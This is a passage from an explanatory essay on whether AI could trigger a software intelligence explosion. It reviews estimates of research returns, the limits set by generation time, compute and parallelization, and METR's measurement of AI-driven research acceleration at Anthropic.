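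If improvements come in separate rounds that each take at least a month, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period. Each adds a finite amount, so A can't reach infinity by any date, however large the improvements are. A singularity requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the rounds must shorten quickly enough for their total length to be finite. Rounds of a half, a quarter and an eighth of a year, and so on, meet this condition because they add up to one year, but rounds of a half, a third and a quarter of a year, and so on, would not produce a singularity because their total length grows without limit.

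Ord proves that a singularity occurs if and only if the rounds take a finite total time and A grows without bound over those rounds. The size of each improvement hardly matters. If the rounds shorten fast enough, adding one unit to A each time is enough to produce a singularity, but otherwise even multiplying A by an enormous factor each time is not.

In the earlier case with β at 0.5, each doubling of AI efficiency took 71% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took a year, the eleventh would take about 11 days and the twenty-first less than nine hours. But if a training run lasts a month, it can't deliver separate doublings 11 days apart. It could deliver several at once, so growth might stay faster than exponential for a while, but efficiency would no longer become infinite in a finite time, as it does in the model.

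Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can shrink towards zero. Some rounds of improvement are already short, since an AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds. But those tools are a small part of what makes a system good at research, and improving them repeatedly would probably soon stop helping. Training a better model takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making equipment can take decades. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises a related difficulty, the limits on how much research can run in parallel.

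If the rounds reach a minimum length, Ord expects an explosion to go through several phases. Progress is exponential at first, at the rate set by human researchers. It becomes faster than exponential while AI shortens the rounds, then returns to exponential at a much higher rate once the rounds can't get any shorter. Eventually it levels off as the technology approaches some limit.

A measured value of r above one over some range is therefore evidence of acceleration over that range, but it can't establish that a singularity will follow. Ord suggests that AI companies report their generation times as well. He also warns that the absence of a singularity would not be reassuring. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the human pace.

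## Estimating the returns to AI research itself

Researchers estimate r for AI software much as they do for computer chips, by dividing the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. Both growth rates are hard to measure, and published values of r range from below one to about four.

### Published estimates

The most recent estimate comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, an October 2026 paper by Karthik Tadepalli of the research institute GovAI. Tadepalli puts the growth of efficiency at 0.92 a year and the growth of research effort at 0.86, both compounded continuously. In other words, the computing power needed for a given task falls about 2.5-fold each year while the research staff grows about 2.4-fold. The ratio is

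r = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

Each doubling of cumulative research then makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. The gain must be at least 2 times to keep the self-improvement loop from slowing down.

The 0.92 is a weighted average of four measurements. Half the weight goes to the fall in the price of running openly available models at a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, which is 1.17 a year after allowing for cheaper hardware. Tadepalli divides the other half equally among the fall in computing needed to train language models to a fixed standard (0.99), the same measure for image recognition (0.92), and an estimate that counts only improvements that help at any scale of training (0.09). Used alone, the first measurement would give an r of about 1.4, and the last would give about 0.1.

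The 0.86 comes from headcounts at leading AI companies since late 2022. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23% a year, and using that figure would raise r to 4 or more. Counting computing power for experiments as part of the research effort would lower r to 0.8.

Earlier studies examined other fields and used other measures of effort. *Estimating idea production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) studied computer chess. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) compared rates of progress in several areas with the growth of research. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) relied on evidence from computer vision. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) measured effort by the number of published papers.

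| Study | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

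Most of the central values are above one, but only the range for language models lies entirely above it. Three of the studies also overlap, since they all draw on progress in computer vision. The lowest value comes from chess, the field with the best record of results. Chess programs have ratings for each year, whereas Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of progress for each of their fields and had to assume it was constant.

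### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

An r above one is enough for acceleration only if AI can do all the research. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some share of the tasks, and these bottleneck tasks cap the speed of research however much AI labour there is.

The ceiling rises as AI takes over more tasks. Tadepalli's second condition is that the ceiling at least doubles with each doubling of cumulative research. Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. If only efficiency improves, AI labour becomes more plentiful, but the tasks that only people can do still limit progress. A fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks if only capability improves.

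To estimate how fast the human share shrinks, Tadepalli uses the "time horizon" measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to software and the rest to more computing power. He calculates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work.

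If the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is 0.61, the capability returns are 3.45 (range 0.60 to 8.22). At 3.45, each doubling of cumulative research divides the human share by about 2.5 and multiplies the ceiling by about 11.

This estimate is less secure than it looks because the data on long tasks are thin. The 60% depends on a curve fitted to 15 tasks, the only ones over four hours for which METR had measured human times. Fitting the curve to every task over one hour would lower the capability returns to about 1.4. Assuming an elasticity of zero, the bottom of Tadepalli's range, would have nearly the same effect, and making both changes would lower the returns to about 0.5.

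Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in the literature. The efficiency condition held in 56% of them, the capability condition in 85%, and both in 49%. He does not treat the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence and the data are noisy and historical. Trusting one source of efficiency data more than another would have changed the share considerably, since it was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so the 49% doesn't account for a possible shortage of it.

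### How quickly progress would accelerate

Chan and colleagues calculated how long progress would take to become ten times faster once AI did all the research. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly the current pace of software progress, progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months.

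How long the acceleration takes depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. Halving λ and β leaves r unchanged but halves the difference, and the acceleration then takes about 32 months. The table gives the results for other values. The first doubling takes 4.5 months in every case.

| λ | r | Improvement in A before progress is ten times faster | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.39 | 370-fold | 17 months |
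| 1.00 | 1.39 | 3,900-fold | 23 months |
| 0.70 | 1.39 | 130,000-fold | 32 months |
| 1.00 | 1.07 | 2-quadrillion-fold | 7.6 years |

The first row is hard to believe, because a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic. They think the data are too poor to pin down λ and β separately, though their ratio, r, may still be about right. If r is 1.39, the second and third rows are therefore better guides than the first row's 17 months.

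The last row uses Tadepalli's central estimate, in which r is barely above one. This meets the condition for an explosion, but a tenfold acceleration might never happen, because software would have to improve two-quadrillion-fold first and would probably reach some physical limit long before that.

The calculation could also underestimate the speed of progress. It assumes that AI researchers start at today's pace, although Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. A workforce of that size might speed up progress at once. But the ninth doubling in the 17-month case would take about two weeks, while a large training run can take three months or more, so generation time could limit progress before then.

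### Computing power for experiments

The most serious objection to these estimates is that they credit researchers with some progress that came from computing power, since AI companies were buying far more chips while they were hiring researchers. The estimates of r are therefore too high for a loop that has to run on a fixed stock of computers.

Some software improvements also help only in large training runs. Tadepalli cites a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only about a 2.6-fold gain did not depend on scale.

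Ho and Whitfill estimate from OpenAI's spending that about two-thirds of research money goes on computing and one-third on people. If the two combine in Cobb–Douglas form and computing power stops growing, extra AI labour has only a third of the effect on research that growth in both would have. They conclude that their estimates of r should be divided by three, which reduces even the 1.89 for language models to 0.63.

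A second estimate uses growth rates at AI companies, where efficiency grows at 1.1 a year, computing at 1.3 and staff at 0.85. Weighting computing by two-thirds gives an r of about 0.96 when both inputs grow and about 0.3 when only labour grows. By this estimate, software alone could not sustain an explosion.

The correction could be too harsh or too lenient, depending on how easily AI labour can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated this in two ways in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* When they counted all research computing, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which means labour can replace computing fairly easily. When they counted only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, the elasticity was indistinguishable from zero. If it is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra computing, and there is no software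 explosion whatever the value of r.

More efficient software would not remove that limit. It reduces the compute each experiment needs, but it also makes the largest training runs more powerful, so experiments have to grow to keep up. The limit matters much less if researchers can use small experiments to learn what works at large scale. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs in some cases, and that AI could find better ways to do so. Nobody has enough data to say how far this can go. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers and comparing how much each group discovers.

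### Other sources of error

Counts of papers and staff miss much of the research that AI companies use. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, borrowed an important component from computer vision, and a count of language papers would leave that vision research out. If academic research has grown more slowly than company research, as Ho and Whitfill think likely, including it would lower the estimated growth of research effort and raise the estimate of r. Including neighbouring fields that have grown faster would have the opposite effect.

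Most of the estimates also measure how much computing it takes to train a system, but the size of an AI workforce depends on how much it takes to run one. Nobody knows whether this makes r too high or too low. The error may be modest, since Tadepalli's figure for running a system, 1.17 a year, is not far from the 0.99 for training. But companies can reduce the computing needed to run a model by using more to train it, and to the extent that they did, the 1.17 overstates what they could achieve with a fixed stock of computers.

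Estimates of r are probably too low for two reasons. Most ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, including better software tools around it. They also treat a more capable researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace an outstanding one, gains in capability are worth more than these estimates imply.

Finally, a very large workforce may not be able to divide the research usefully. The parameter λ allows for duplicated work, but it still implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that there is a limit to how much research people or machines can usefully do at once. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and a million researchers need a way to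 learn from one another and avoid pursuing the same ideas. Better tools, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents, raise this limit over time.

If the ceiling rises as fast as the AI workforce, Trammell's model gives the usual result. If it rises more slowly, the explosion is slower, or growth settles at a higher constant rate. So in this model, an r above one no longer guarantees a software explosion, though an r below one still rules it out. Trammell suggests measuring the ceiling by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time.

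### Measured acceleration at Anthropic

AI is already speeding up AI research. METR spent 11 weeks working with Anthropic's internal data and staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models gave 1.4 times. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

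Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) highlights METR's finding that no clear bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns would prevent further acceleration, but notes that the analysis of bottlenecks was redacted.

AI progress has sped up much less than code output has grown. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold increase in lines of code per engineer by the second quarter of 2026, and says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Even if engineers did become eight times as productive at coding, experiments and decisions about what to try next would still be bottlenecks.

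A doubling of the pace of progress also doesn't show that r is above one. If λ were one and AI tools doubled effective research effort overnight, progress would become twice as fast whether β was 0.5, which would make self-improvement accelerate, or 2, which would make it slow down.

Anthropic's stock of computers was not fixed. METR was confident that *faster* growth in training computing did not explain the acceleration, but ordinary growth continued throughout. Its measure of progress was also an index of benchmark scores, which doesn't measure how much research labour each improvement supplied. The doubling therefore can't be used in the ratio that defines r.

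According to Chan et al., *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al., 2026) examines when AI can keep progress accelerating without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Burtsev (2026) derives a closely related threshold in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. In Burtsev's basic model, extra spending or compute speeds up progress but doesn't move a system across the threshold. A system can also cross it while the acceleration is still too slight to notice.

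Finding out which side of the threshold a company is on would require data from several generations of AI, including how the company divides its spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. On the evidence available in July 2026, Cunningham and colleagues found that the productivity gains had not yet reached the threshold, though Chan and colleagues say newer systems are probably approaching it.
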